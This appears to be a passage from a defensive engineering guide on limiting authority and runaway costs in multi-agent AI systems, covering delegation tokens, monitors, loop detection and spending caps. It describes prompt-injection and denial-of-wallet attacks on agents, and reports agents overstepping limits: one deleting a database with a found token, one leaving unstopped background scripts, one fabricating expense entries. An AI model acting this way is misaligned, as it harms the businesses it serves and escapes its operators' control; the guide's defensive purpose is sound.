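Here *k* is a secret that the issuing server keeps, and "id" identifies the token. The token contains the id, the list of restrictions and only the latest code. Suppose the assistant holds a read-only token with the code *s*₁. It can compute *s*₂ and hand the subagent a token that is also limited to the printing firm. The subagent can add more restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove "printing firm only" because it would need *s*₁ and has only *s*₂. The database recomputes the codes from *k* and rejects any token whose code doesn't match.

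Time limits work the same way. When macaroons are used with OAuth as Madden (2024) describes, a token expires at the earliest time set anywhere in the chain, so a subagent can shorten its token's life but not extend it.

A system that checks macaroons must have *k* or ask another system that does, and anyone with *k* can also create new tokens. Biscuit tokens solve this with public keys. Each restriction is a signed block whose signature also covers the next block's public key, according to the Biscuit library's documentation. The database needs only the first public key, which can check tokens but can't create them. If anyone changes or removes a block, the signature check fails.

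Both formats allow a token to be narrowed, but neither requires it. An assistant that forwards its own token unchanged gives the subagent all of its authority. The subagent also must not be able to find the parent's token, for example in a shared folder or shared environment variables. The harness should therefore create the subagent's token, and the model should never handle either token.

*AgentCap* (2026) builds more of the rule into the system that issues tokens. It requires an explicit rule for which types of agent may delegate to which, and it applies default limits when the delegating agent sets none. Each time an agent uses a token, it checks the whole chain from the newest token back to the original.

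### Binding a token to its holder

Anyone with a copy of an ordinary token can use it. PocketOS lost its database after its agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file. To make copies less useful, the issuer can bind a token to a cryptographic key that belongs to one workload, meaning one running program. The program then has to prove with each request that it holds the private half of the key, so an agent that finds only the token can't use it.

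Binding a token to a workload's key doesn't stop a hijacked agent from misusing its own token from its own workload. It also can't separate a parent agent from its subagents when they all run inside one program, as they often do in a coding tool, because they share that program's key. A builder who wants binding between agents has to run them separately, which takes more work and more machines.

Dantuluri and Sundi rated nine standards against their eight protections. None covered them all. Three of the columns matter most here.

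| Mechanism | Records who delegated | Narrows authority | Stops a thief from using the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Yes | Partly | No |
| Macaroons and Biscuit | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Binding to a key (mutual TLS or DPoP) | No | No | Yes |

The ratings are their own reading of the specifications, and "yes" for token exchange seems generous because the record is optional and hard to verify. But the table does show why buying just one of these isn't enough.

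### One lost restriction, twice

Suppose an employee asks the invoice assistant, "Have we paid the printing firm everything we owe? Just check, don't change anything." The firm's latest email, sent before the company's payment arrived, is a reminder about invoice 4471. Nobody is attacking the company. In both versions below, when the assistant delegates the task, it mistakenly leaves out the instruction not to change anything.

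| Step | Same token for everyone | Attenuated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The run starts | The assistant has its usual token, which covers reading mail, editing suppliers and proposing payments | The harness issues a token for a payment question. It covers reading the firm's mail, record and invoices for ten minutes |
| The assistant starts a subagent with the task "sort out invoice 4471" | The subagent gets the same token | The harness issues a narrower token, which covers reading that invoice and its payments for five minutes |
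| The subagent reads the reminder and tries to propose a payment | The payment system accepts the proposal, because the token is valid | The payment system refuses, because the token doesn't cover proposals |
| The run ends | An approver sees a familiar supplier and the expected amount, and pays the invoice a second time | The subagent looks up the invoice, finds the earlier payment and reports it |

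Attenuation moved the restriction into something the assistant couldn't leave out, though the assistant was no better at passing on instructions. For the second version to work, the harness also had to identify this as a question, not a request to pay, before the run began.

### The broker experiment

Dantuluri and Sundi combined most of these ideas in a broker, a program that sits between agents and their tools. At each delegation, the broker issues a new token that covers only the subtask, expires quickly and works only for the subagent's own workload. It also checks every tool call.

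They then measured how many actions a compromised subagent could take in 2,000 randomly generated delegation scenarios. The synthetic environment had 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. The subagent could take all 8,100 in every scenario with one shared token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker.

The size of that difference is unsurprising, because Dantuluri and Sundi compared a subagent token that lists one or two actions with a shared token that permits everything. A company that already gives its agents limited credentials would start from far fewer than 8,100. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the figure depends on how big the environment is relative to the task. They stress instead that the subagent's reach does not grow with the environment, which matters for a company that keeps adding tools.

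The attacks on the broker itself are more useful evidence. The broker resisted 11 attempts to forge, widen or reuse tokens in ways its design forbids, and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. As expected, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop. Calls to a separate server would take longer, but still far less time than a model needs to respond.

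Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code. They also tested the broker without a live model, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would fail at legitimate work because their tokens were too narrow, the drawback a buyer would most want to know about.

### What attenuation cannot stop

DelegateGuard, a monitor outside the model, gives each agent a grant that specifies its purpose, the kinds of data the agent may handle, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to, and how many more times it may delegate. An agent can pass on a grant only if the new purpose falls within the old one, the data, operations and destinations are subsets of the old ones, and the remaining number of delegations is smaller. The prototype's grants have no expiry times.

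Tran-Truong and colleagues first ran 45 attacks across five kinds of office work, such as sorting email and summarising contracts. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. As they acknowledge, this result mostly confirms that the code follows its own rules, because every attack either asked for something outside the grant or used a withdrawn grant.

They then tested the limits of the grants with 26 attacks, most of which stayed within what the agent was allowed to do.

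| Defence | Attacks that leaked data, of 26 | Legitimate tasks blocked, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| A fixed list of allowed destinations | 3 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |
| A filter that blocks any message containing the secret | 0 | 4 |

On this test, DelegateGuard did no better than a simple list. It did do better in ten other cases, which it blocked and the list allowed. In five of them, an agent tried to send the wrong kind of data to an allowed destination. In the other five, an agent tried to continue after someone had cancelled the task.

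All three leaks happened in code review, where the agent had to post a comment that outsiders could read. An attacker could get it to include details of an unannounced security flaw. In a longer test with conversations between agents, leaks fell from 38 of 45 attacked runs to 9, and all 9 were again in code review.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can avoid the problem. Write the monitor's decision as

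*D*(*h*, *p*, *o*, *L*, *s*)

where *h* is the agent, *p* its purpose, *o* the operation, *L* the labels on the data and *s* the destination. The monitor can also look at the chain of delegation, but not at the content or length of the message. Take a legitimate message that it has to allow, and replace the text with a secret while keeping everything else the same. The monitor receives the same inputs, so it makes the same decision and allows the secret through. Anyone who can read the destination can then read the secret.

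The proof is short and looks correct, but it assumes that the labels stay the same when the text changes. If trusted software attached the labels and the agent couldn't drop them, the monitor could catch some swaps, such as another supplier's bank details in an email to the printing firm. It still couldn't catch misuse of information that the agent is supposed to send for the task.

The same applies to actions other than sending messages. Suppose a subagent's task is to enter a supplier's new account number. Its token can limit it to that supplier and that field, but not to the right number unless somebody has already confirmed it. If the number comes from a forged letter, the subagent can enter it without exceeding its authority. Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocks confused deputies, but it can only do so when the attacker needs an action the token doesn't allow. The invoice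 company would still need finance to confirm new accounts by phone.

### Who decides what a subtask needs?

Employees write requests like "sort out the printing firm" rather than asking for permissions, so a person or a system has to turn each request into a list of actions.

DelegateGuard leaves this to a trusted component called an adapter, which uses fixed templates in the prototype. To test its importance, Tran-Truong and colleagues kept the monitor the same and tried 11 versions of the adapter's output. Adding one external destination "for convenience" let 30 of the 45 attacks through. Three other mistakes, such as leaving out permission to send, blocked all 45 legitimate actions, and several more made no difference.

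People quickly notice when a grant is too narrow because work stops, but they can miss an overly broad one for months. People tired of blocked work also tend to broaden grants. It makes sense to start narrow and record who approved each addition.

Letting the parent model choose the child's grant would be easiest, since the parent writes the subtask, but it could grant more authority than the subtask needs. Attenuation limits the harm by preventing the parent from granting more than it has, but the subset rule doesn't require a tighter grant than that. In DelegateGuard, a child's grant could match its parent's in everything except the number of further delegations and still be valid. A parent that has just read a hostile email also shouldn't choose the grant, because the email may have manipulated it.

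Software can infer the permissions instead. *CAPMAS* trains a separate model to infer the necessary permissions from a request in ordinary language. PAuth, a system that Dantuluri and Sundi describe, uses the request to work out which values a tool call may contain, so that a server can check whether an amount or a recipient came from the task or from injected text. Either could save users from selecting many permissions in menus, but both still have to interpret vague requests and will sometimes get them wrong. The software that infers permissions should read only what the user typed. If it also reads mail or files that the agent has collected since, an attacker could use their contents to set the permissions.

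The task menu suggested earlier for the invoice assistant determines what the first agent may do, but not what a subagent needs, because no employee sees the subtask. The company could define a few types of subagent in advance and set the maximum permissions for each. A "reader" could look up invoices and suppliers, and a "corrector" could change the contact details of one named supplier. No subagent could propose payments. The parent agent could request fewer permissions for a subagent, but only a person could grant more.

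"Resolve the mismatch on invoice 4471" could mean finding the cause or changing a record. With these types, the assistant would start a reader, which would suggest a correction, and the assistant would ask the employee before anyone changed the record. Answering 80 such questions in a monthly clean-up would be tiresome, so the employee should get those corrections as one list.

A company can do much of this without new kinds of token. In Claude Code, a builder can use *mcpServers* to give the reader its own connection to the supplier database, with a read-only credential, and use *tools* to exclude the main connection and the shell. The builder can test this by sending an edit to a dummy supplier directly over the reader's connection and confirming that the database refuses it. If the parent and the reader appear in the log under the same credential, the reader is still using its parent's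 authority.

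## Find loops and agent spawning that nothing stops

A subagent with a narrow, read-only token can still look up the same invoice 10,000 times. Attenuation limits which actions an agent can take, but usually not how often it takes them or how many more agents it starts, so a reviewer has to check for those limits separately.

### When repetition is a failure

Agents have to repeat steps to be useful. The invoice assistant may make several hundred calls to clean up 80 invoices, which is fine because the list runs out. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "infinite agentic loop" for a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering costly actions or enlarging the agent's stored history, and no effective bound covers it. A feedback path is a route from an agent's output back to more work.

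The definition applies to the path, not to any single run, so a retry that nearly always works the second time still counts if nothing would end repeated failures. Such loops aren't strictly infinite, since they eventually end when the money runs out or somebody notices. An agent with a limit of 50 turns can waste all 50, so a bound doesn't guarantee progress. But a reviewer can confirm the limit by reading the code, whereas judging progress requires working out what the agent was trying to do.

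| Form | How it could happen in the invoice assistant | What decides on another round |
|---|---|---|
| Retry after failure | The harness rejects a badly formatted correction and asks the model to try again | Whether the model gets the format right |
| Repeated tool calls | The assistant can't find an invoice in the mailbox, so it rewords the search | Whether the model gives up |
| Agents answering each other | The records agent asks the payments agent to clarify something and gets a question back | Whether either model stops replying |
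| Workflow cycle | A checking step returns a draft correction to the drafting step whenever it finds a fault | Whether the checker accepts the draft |
| Agents starting agents | A subagent can't resolve a mismatch, so it starts another with the same task | Whether some subagent stops delegating |

Agents can also form a loop without exchanging messages. *I Watched an AI Agent Fabricate $47,000 in Expenses Before Anyone Noticed* (Ugochukwu, 2026) describes a logistics company where one agent rearranged warehouse stock to shorten walking distances and another planned delivery routes. Each rearrangement triggered new routes, which triggered another rearrangement. Forklifts moved pallets back and forth for 11 hours, and the time to pick an order rose from six minutes to 40. The company is anonymous, so nobody can check the story, but the mechanism is plausible. A limit on each run probably wouldn't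 have helped, because a run could finish normally and still trigger the next one.

### Why an exit is not a bound

Every loop in the table has an exit that depends on what a model does. If the model has a 20% chance of stopping after each round, the chance that it is still going after 20 rounds is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. If 200 employees each start five runs a day, about 12 of those 1,000 runs will go past 20 rounds.

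That calculation is optimistic because it treats each round as an independent chance to stop. In a real loop, the same cause usually persists from round to round. A two-cent rounding difference is still there when another subagent looks at it, so the chance of stopping may be close to zero every time. Telling the model to give up after three attempts is only slightly better, because a new subagent may have no record of the earlier attempts.

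A cap on an inner loop fails for a different reason. Suppose each subagent may take at most ten turns, and the assistant starts a new subagent whenever the last one reports a mismatch. Then

total subagent turns ≤ 10 × number of subagents started

A cap on turns per agent doesn't limit the total number of turns if there is no limit on the number of subagents. The subagents may never reach the cap. If each one finishes in four turns, the log will contain thousands of short, apparently successful runs.

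Most popular frameworks offer a limit on turns or steps, but according to Hou and colleagues, developers leave these limits out, misconfigure them or attach them to the wrong part of the path. Finding *max_turns* in the code is therefore little evidence that a loop will stop.

### How IAL-Scan searches for unbounded paths

Hou and colleagues built a tool, IAL-Scan, that looks for these paths without running the code:

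1. It translates each project into a common list of facts, such as model calls, tool calls, retries, saved history, limits and exits. This matters because frameworks often create a loop through settings that connect two steps, with no visible loop in the code.
2. It builds a graph in which arrows show what can lead to what.
3. It finds groups of nodes that can all reach one another, which means the agent can go round. It ignores exits at this stage, since a run may never take them.
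4. It keeps the groups that a real request can reach and that contain a costly action or a growing history. For each, it identifies what decides on another round.
5. It checks whether a limit covers that decision or the whole path. A cap on a nested agent doesn't count if an outer loop can keep calling that agent.
6. A language model discards candidates that the code shows to be harmless, and two researchers review the rest.

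The open-source project bisheng, for example, calls a model in a loop that ends only when the model's reply contains no tool request. When a reply requests a web search, the code adds the request and a tool message to the history, then sends the longer history back to the model. The code's *break* command exits only a small inner loop that works through the tool requests in one reply, though a hurried reviewer might think it stops the outer loop.

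A sample assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar gap. If the model returns nothing usable, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" and tries again, with no limit on attempts. Each failed attempt makes the next one longer.

The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public repositories of Python agent projects. It found 340 candidates, which the language model reduced to 74 reports. The researchers confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects.

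| Failure pattern | Confirmed failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a bound | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a bound | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycles without an effective bound | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the system without a bound | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback through runners, delegation or evaluators | 5 | 4 |

All 68 cases lacked a strong limit on the repeated path. The other causes overlap. A tool's result determined whether the loop retried in 28 cases, the model's output determined when it ended in 26, and 23 had no proper exit.

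Dividing 47 by 6,549 gives 0.7%, but that doesn't estimate the share of company systems with the problem. The sample contains public projects with at least one GitHub star, and many may never have had a real user. Nobody read through the thousands of projects where IAL-Scan found no candidates. The researchers found seven failures it had missed by checking alerts from two simpler methods, which they ran only on the 264 projects with candidates. IAL-Scan also excludes loops in which an agent makes no progress if nothing in the code shows this.

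The figure could also overstate the danger, because "confirmed" means that the researchers read the code and found no effective bound, not that the loop ever ran out of control. The results vary a little between runs. All three runs produced the same 340 candidates, but the language model's filtering kept 68, 64 and 60 of the real failures. The study is good evidence that developers leave these gaps, but weak evidence of how often those gaps cause damage.

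### How the cost grows

Each round of a loop usually costs more than the last because the harness resends the history with every call. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the total input for *N* calls as

*N* · *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 · *T*

where *P* is the fixed number of tokens in every call and *T* is the number that each turn adds. With 5,000 fixed tokens and 1,000 added per turn:

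| Calls | Input tokens in the last call | Total input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 104,000 | 5.45 million |
| 200 | 204,000 | 20.9 million |

Doubling the number of calls almost quadruples the total input. The growth levels off if the harness compresses the history, but the loop can continue from the compressed version.

Prompt caching makes this cheaper. The provider keeps its processed copy of the start of a prompt and charges less for that text when the next call begins with it. Suppose cached input costs a tenth of the normal price. Only 104,000 of the tokens in the 100 calls are new, so the calls cost as much as 639,000 full-price tokens. The 200 calls cost as much as 2.27 million. Caching saves almost 90% in both cases, but doubling the number of calls still multiplies the bill by 3.6. The saving shrinks if the cache expires between calls or the harness changes the beginning of the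 prompt. Caching also doesn't prevent side effects, such as emails sent to a supplier on every round of a loop.

Zhang and colleagues tested agents with two providers, pricing cached input separately, and found that sessions that kept every raw tool result cost 21% to 36% more than sessions that deleted or summarised old results. But on tasks that needed earlier results, agents succeeded only 2 times out of 12 with each provider when the harness deleted those results, compared with 10 and 11 times out of 12 when it kept short summaries.

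Agents that start agents can multiply much faster. If each agent starts three others for five generations, the total is

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364

A sixth generation would bring the total to 1,093. Keeping five generations but having each agent start four subagents instead of three would bring it to 1,365. No single agent in these trees looks extreme, since each makes only three or four requests to start another. If each of the 364 agents makes just ten calls, with the same token counts as before, it sends 95,000 input tokens. Together they send 34.6 million, more than the single agent did in 200 calls. They can also work at the same time, so they could run up these charges in minutes.

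Real trees will usually be smaller because most subagents finish without delegating. But if only the model's judgement keeps the tree small, plans should allow for 364.

### Reports of budget overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) has the broadest collection of incidents and also tests a spending control. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects and found 63 confirmed overruns from 2023 to 2026. The collection also includes 47 entries of related evidence, such as requests for a spending limit that the framework lacked. The category counts cover all 110 entries.

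| Category | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs that users couldn't see properly | 22 |
| Growing context | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| No budget control in the framework | 12 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently dropped | 6 |
| Images and other media that multiplied the cost | 6 |

These categories are rough. A second person who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately with the first (a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They agreed much better on the type of report (a kappa of 0.84). Retry loops are the largest category, but most of the entries don't describe loops.

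The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan chose popular projects partly for their budget settings or complaints about cost, then searched them for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop." A second search started from 20 highly starred projects, and 12 of them had at least one report that seemed to qualify. One person classified those reports, often from only the title and first comment, so they add only modest support.

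The losses in the catalogue are smaller than the headlines suggest. The largest is about $2,150, from a single user. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, in a loop involving its feature for compressing long histories. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user paid for it, but the search was very unlikely to find one, because people rarely report overruns that were prevented.

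### The $47,000 loop

Much of the writing on runaway agents repeats one story. In it, a team ran four agents to research market data, and two of them got stuck asking each other for clarification. The loop ran unnoticed for 11 days and cost $47,000. freeCodeCamp presents the story as fact, next to a Claude Code loop that supposedly cost between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours. That range is so wide that it looks like an estimate, not an amount taken from a bill.

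Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, traces the story to a Medium post, which the news site Tech Startups covered in November 2025. The team behind GetOnStack wrote the post. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises it and warns that it was also a pitch, because GetOnStack was building a platform with spending limits and loop protection. Data Party THU, in *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, republished a shortened version in the first person. None of these three accounts includes an invoice or a log.

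The reported weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 add up to $25,658. The accounts don't explain the remaining $21,342 of the $47,000 total, which may have gone on something else. If the 11-day loop ended in the fourth week, it would have started in the middle of the third, so it can't explain the sevenfold rise in costs in the second.

A loop of that size is possible, though. At $3 per million input tokens, the price in some of Anhaia's example code, $18,400 buys about 6.1 billion tokens. That is enough for a call of 100,000 tokens every ten seconds for a week, and two agents with long histories could use that many. Anhaia says the $47,000 is real but offers no evidence beyond the earlier articles.

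The $47,000 figure also appears in a different story. In the article with the warehouse loop, Ugochukwu describes an expense agent at an unnamed company in Austin that invented restaurants when it couldn't read receipts, creating 340 false entries worth just over $47,000. The article later gives 340 as the number of bug reports that another company's agent misclassified, which makes the article less credible. The matching sums may be a coincidence, but anyone who sees "$47,000" in a presentation about agent risk should ask which story it refers to, and neither story is reliable enough to justify a budget.

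A large bill doesn't prove that an agent was looping. Semafor describes a journalist's unattended agent that cost just under $500, and OpenAI's Codex's explanation was that it had taken its prompt "too literally." Fortune (2026) says Amazon reportedly spent $500 million on AI in a month after rolling out access without usage caps, which heavy use alone could explain.

### Processes that continue after the agent stops

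Better-documented evidence comes from Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave in a test environment where the agents had email, chat and unrestricted shell access. In one case study, someone other than the agents' owner tried four ways to cause an endless loop:

1. The researcher asked an agent called Ash to watch its files until nothing changed. Ash waited about three minutes, reported that the files were stable and stopped.
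2. The researcher asked Ash to write the time of each check into the same file it was monitoring. Ash started two background scripts, neither with an end condition, and reported "Setup Complete!"
3. The researcher asked Ash to compare notes with a second agent, Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of another copy of itself, but ended the conversation after about six minutes.
4. The researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages and always ask a follow-up question. They were still going after nine days and had used about 60,000 tokens.

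The nine-day conversation used only about 60,000 tokens, a total that a single agent passes on its eighth call in the growth calculation above. The conversation was also deliberate, since the instructions told both agents to keep replying.

The background processes are more worrying for a company. Ash wrote its scripts in response to a fairly ordinary monitoring request. During the relay, Flux also set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. A shell script uses no model tokens, so it would not trigger a limit on turns or spending, and stopping the agent doesn't necessarily stop the script. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files instead of one, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill, but it left the existing scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

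These agents ran on Kimi K2.5 with far fewer restrictions than most companies would impose, and the researchers were trying to cause trouble. The case shows that an agent can turn a short request into a permanent process, but not how often that happens.

### Attacks on the bill

An attacker can cause this consumption deliberately to run up the system owner's bill, which is called a denial-of-wallet attack. Zhang and colleagues studied a version in which the attacker controls only the results of one company-approved tool. The tool returns long but believable results that encourage another tool call. The harness keeps those results in the history, so the company pays for them again on every later model call. The attacker needs no stolen credentials, and the agent may still appear to be working on the user's task.

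In 243 test runs with six families of models, the worst session processed 14,293 times as much input as its first call. The ratio is so high partly because the attacks started from requests of only 2 to 10 tokens. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive ordinary session. An attacker would need many such sessions, or one that nothing stopped, to do serious damage. The tests used older models such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may be quicker to abandon a tool that keeps prompting more calls. But the harness handles resending and billing the results, so a better model doesn't remove the vulnerability.

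Zhang and colleagues also scanned 3,830 public repositories for MCP servers and related software. Only 71 had a visible safeguard of the kinds they looked for. This is weak evidence about companies' exposure, because these limits naturally belong in the harness, and the scan covered the software that harnesses connect to.

### How to find unbounded paths in code

The reviewer can start with the graph from the reachability search and look for routes that return to where they began.

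1. List everything that can start a model call, a tool call or another agent. Include retries, workflow connections, message queues, database triggers and scheduled jobs as well as ordinary loops.
2. Draw an arrow from each item to whatever it can start, and mark every circular route. Include routes through shared data, such as a supplier record that one agent changes and another monitors.
3. For each route, write down what decides on another round. It may be a counter, a clock, the model's reply, a tool's result, an error or a change in the data. Only the counter and the clock will end the route regardless of what the model does.
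4. Find the limit and check what it counts. See whether a retry, a new conversation or a new subagent resets it to zero.
5. Assume that the model never produces the answer the loop is waiting for. Someone should be able to point to the line of code or the setting that would end the run. If the best answer is that the model will notice, the path has no bound.
6. Note what each round adds, such as a longer history, another agent, a background process or an email.

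In the invoice assistant, the circular route runs from the assistant to a subagent and back, with the subagent reporting a two-cent mismatch. Whether another round starts depends on how the model interprets that report. The ten-turn limit restarts with every subagent, so the route fails at step 4.

IAL-Scan can help with Python projects that use one of its eight frameworks. For other projects, a coding agent can do a first search, but it will miss some failures. When Hou and colleagues gave Codex up to three minutes for each of the 264 projects, it found 50 of the 68 confirmed failures, and in 75 projects it ran out of time or hit an error. More time would probably help. Codex also raised many false alarms, so someone still has to read the code.

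### How to find them in logs

Logs can reveal loops that the code review missed if every entry includes the ID of the original request. Without that ID, a thousand subagents started by one request look like unrelated short tasks. The log should also record each agent's parent, the tool and its arguments, the tokens used and the reason the run ended.

Anhaia suggests computing a short code from each tool call's name and arguments, so that an exact repeat produces the same code. This takes little compute and catches the simplest loops, but it misses loops in which the model rewords its request each time, because each new wording produces a new code. Grouping calls by the record they concern helps catch these loops too. For example, forty questions about invoice 4471 are suspicious even if each is worded differently.

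| Sign in the log | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The same tool call appears several times under one request | The agent is waiting for a slow job to finish |
| Many calls concern one record, but the record never changes | The case is genuinely difficult |
| Input grows with every call and no new result appears | The agent is reading a long document |
| Two agents keep alternating with no new information from outside | They are working through a long list |
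| One request has several generations of subagents | An employee asked for a large batch of work |
| A script or scheduled job is still active after its run ended | Someone asked for permanent monitoring |

The first search should sort original requests by total calls, total tokens and number of agents, so that a reviewer can inspect the largest few in each list. A loop that has just started won't stand out, so repeating the search every day is worthwhile for a new system. The last sign in the table requires a different check, because a finished run writes no more log entries. Someone has to list the processes and scheduled jobs on the machine and check whether any request still needs each one.

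It also helps to check whether a person is keeping the conversation going. Shapira and colleagues designed their loop experiment after an owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and took one down. A user had been prompting the agents every few messages to write more, so they weren't in an endless loop.

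## Set limits on turns, depth, parallel agents and spending

A counter outside the model can end a loop that the model would continue, but only if it counts the right thing. In the two-cent loop, for example, the ten-turn limit restarted with every subagent. Other common limits also have gaps.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Rounds taken by one agent | The cost of each round, and the turns of any agents it starts |
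| Elapsed time | How long a run lasts | How much happens in that time, and scripts that outlive the run |
| Spawn depth | Generations of subagents | How many subagents each generation contains |
| Fan-out | Subagents started by each agent | How many generations follow |
| Agents running at once | The rate of work | The total over a long run |
| Tokens | Text that the models process | The price per token, and charges for tools |
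| Money | The bill, if the cap counts every charge | Harm that costs little to cause |
| Calls that change outside systems | The number of emails, edits or payments | The size of each one |

Limits on depth or concurrency would not stop the two-cent loop. The assistant starts one subagent, waits for its report, and then starts the next. Only one subagent runs at a time, and none starts subagents of its own, so the loop could continue all weekend.

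A concurrency limit caps the rate of spending. If the limit is 20 subagents and each makes a 5-cent model call every ten seconds, the run makes 7,200 calls and costs $360 an hour for as long as it lasts. Adding a two-hour time limit would cap the total at $720.

Depth and fan-out limits also work better together. With three generations of subagents and at most four subagents per agent, a run can have up to 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 agents. If each may take ten turns, the run can take up to 850. This works only if the fan-out limit counts every subagent an agent starts, including those that have finished. Otherwise, the agent can replace each one that finishes, and the total has no bound.

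A spending cap doesn't limit damage. PocketOS lost its database to a single request, which would have fit almost any budget. If each supplier email costs the invoice assistant one cent in tokens, a $5 cap allows 500 emails. Risky changes therefore need their own limit, such as three bank account changes a day. The supplier database should keep the count, because a counter in the harness may restart with each run. Irreversible actions also need approval, because even the first change within the limit could be wrong.

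### What current products allow by default

Anthropic's documentation confirms the defaults usually reported for Claude Code, which allow up to three generations of subagents and 20 running at once, with no limit on the total. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the same software, has no default limit on turns or spending. The table also covers OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents (*Nested sub-agents and authentication*), and Docker's tool for running agents (*Budget*).

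| Product | Limit | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Generations of subagents | 3 |
| Claude Code | Subagents running at once | 20 per session |
| Claude Code | Total subagents in a session | No limit |
| Agent SDK | Turns | No limit |
| Agent SDK | Spending | No limit |
| OpenClaw | Generations of subagents | 5 |
| OpenClaw | Active subagents per agent | 5 |
| OpenClaw | Subagents executing at once, per agent | 8 |
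| Docker's agent tool | Money, tokens and working time | No limit |

Anthropic first let Claude Code subagents start their own subagents in June 2026, and it has changed Claude Code's limits several times since then. The later dates come from Anthropic's changelog.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic introduces nested subagents, up to five generations |
| 17 July | It limits each session to 200 subagents in total |
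| 21 July | It limits subagents running at once to 20 and turns nesting off by default |
| 24 July | It turns nesting back on, up to three generations |
| 7 August | It removes the 200-subagent limit |

Claude Code had a default limit on total subagents for only three weeks. According to the changelog entry for its removal, long-running sessions can now keep starting new agents, which suggests that the limit was blocking legitimate work. A company can still set lower limits on depth and concurrency.

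Claude Code's limit of 20 running subagents has exceptions. It doesn't apply in sessions that use the ultracode effort setting. A resumed subagent takes a slot, but Claude Code doesn't check the limit before resuming it, so more than 20 can run at once. Agent teams and workflows have their own limits.

OpenClaw gives each nested agent its own subagent slots. If every agent had five active subagents, five generations would contain 3,905 of them at once (5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125). A real task is unlikely to reach that total, but someone who reads "five subagents per agent" may expect a much smaller number.

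Claude Code's spending controls depend on how people use it. LinuxJedi's blog post *When the docs fall short* quotes Anthropic's documentation as limiting the command-line budget option to "print mode only," which runs without a person at the keyboard. For interactive use, companies can set spending limits for each developer through Anthropic's gateway and, since 31 October, shared monthly budgets for groups. A subscription's usage limit may only pause a loop, because since August Claude Code has automatically continued a session when the limit resets, unless the user turns this off.

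*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) compared eight other frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. All of them could limit iterations and time, but none had a built-in cost budget or a rule for dividing one among agents. The comparison leaves out Anthropic's and Docker's products, which do have cost budgets.

### Why an alert is not a cap

An alert goes out after an agent has spent the money, and a person still has to stop the run. In the example that costs $360 an hour, if an alert goes out at $100 and the person on call takes 45 minutes to respond, the agents will have spent another $270 by then.

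Some caps also take effect late. The Agent SDK compares spending with the cap only after each response arrives, because the cost isn't available until then. The response that reaches the cap still completes, and subagents may spend more before they stop. With a $5 cap, 20 subagents that are each partway through a 30-cent response could cause an overrun of up to $6, more than the cap itself. Anthropic advises leaving headroom for such overruns.

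The Agent SDK's spending cap covers the whole tree of agents. Since July, reaching the cap has blocked new subagents and stopped background ones, according to Anthropic's *Week 30 · July 20–24, 2026* (2026). Spending adds up across messages in a conversation, but clearing the conversation resets the total. The turn limit is weaker because it can restart for a queued message.

### How to reserve money before each call

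To stop a call that the budget can't cover, the harness has to estimate its cost before sending it:

1. The harness counts the input tokens, adds the longest output it will allow and works out the price of both.
2. In one indivisible step, it checks that the remaining budget covers this estimate and subtracts it.
3. If the budget is too small, it refuses the call and nothing reaches the provider.
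4. After the response, it replaces the estimate with the actual cost and returns the difference to the budget.

Suppose input costs $3 per million tokens and output costs $15. The harness must reserve 30 + 6 = 36 cents for a call with 100,000 input tokens and a limit of 4,000 output tokens. If the model writes only 1,000 tokens, the call costs 31.5 cents and the harness returns the other 4.5 cents.

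At every moment, the ledger must satisfy

money spent + money reserved ≤ budget

If no call costs more than the amount reserved for it, total spending cannot exceed the budget. A ledger updated only after responses arrive cannot guarantee this.

The indivisible step matters when agents share a budget. For example, the invoice assistant might have $10 left when five subagents each try to reserve $4 at the same moment.

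| Subagent | Check and subtraction as separate steps | One indivisible (atomic) step |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sees $10, reserves $4 | Sees $10, reserves $4 |
| B | Sees $10, reserves $4 | Sees $6, reserves $4 |
| C | Sees $10, reserves $4 | Sees $2, gets a refusal |
| D | Sees $10, reserves $4 | Sees $2, gets a refusal |
| E | Sees $10, reserves $4 | Sees $2, gets a refusal |
| Total committed | $20 | $8 |

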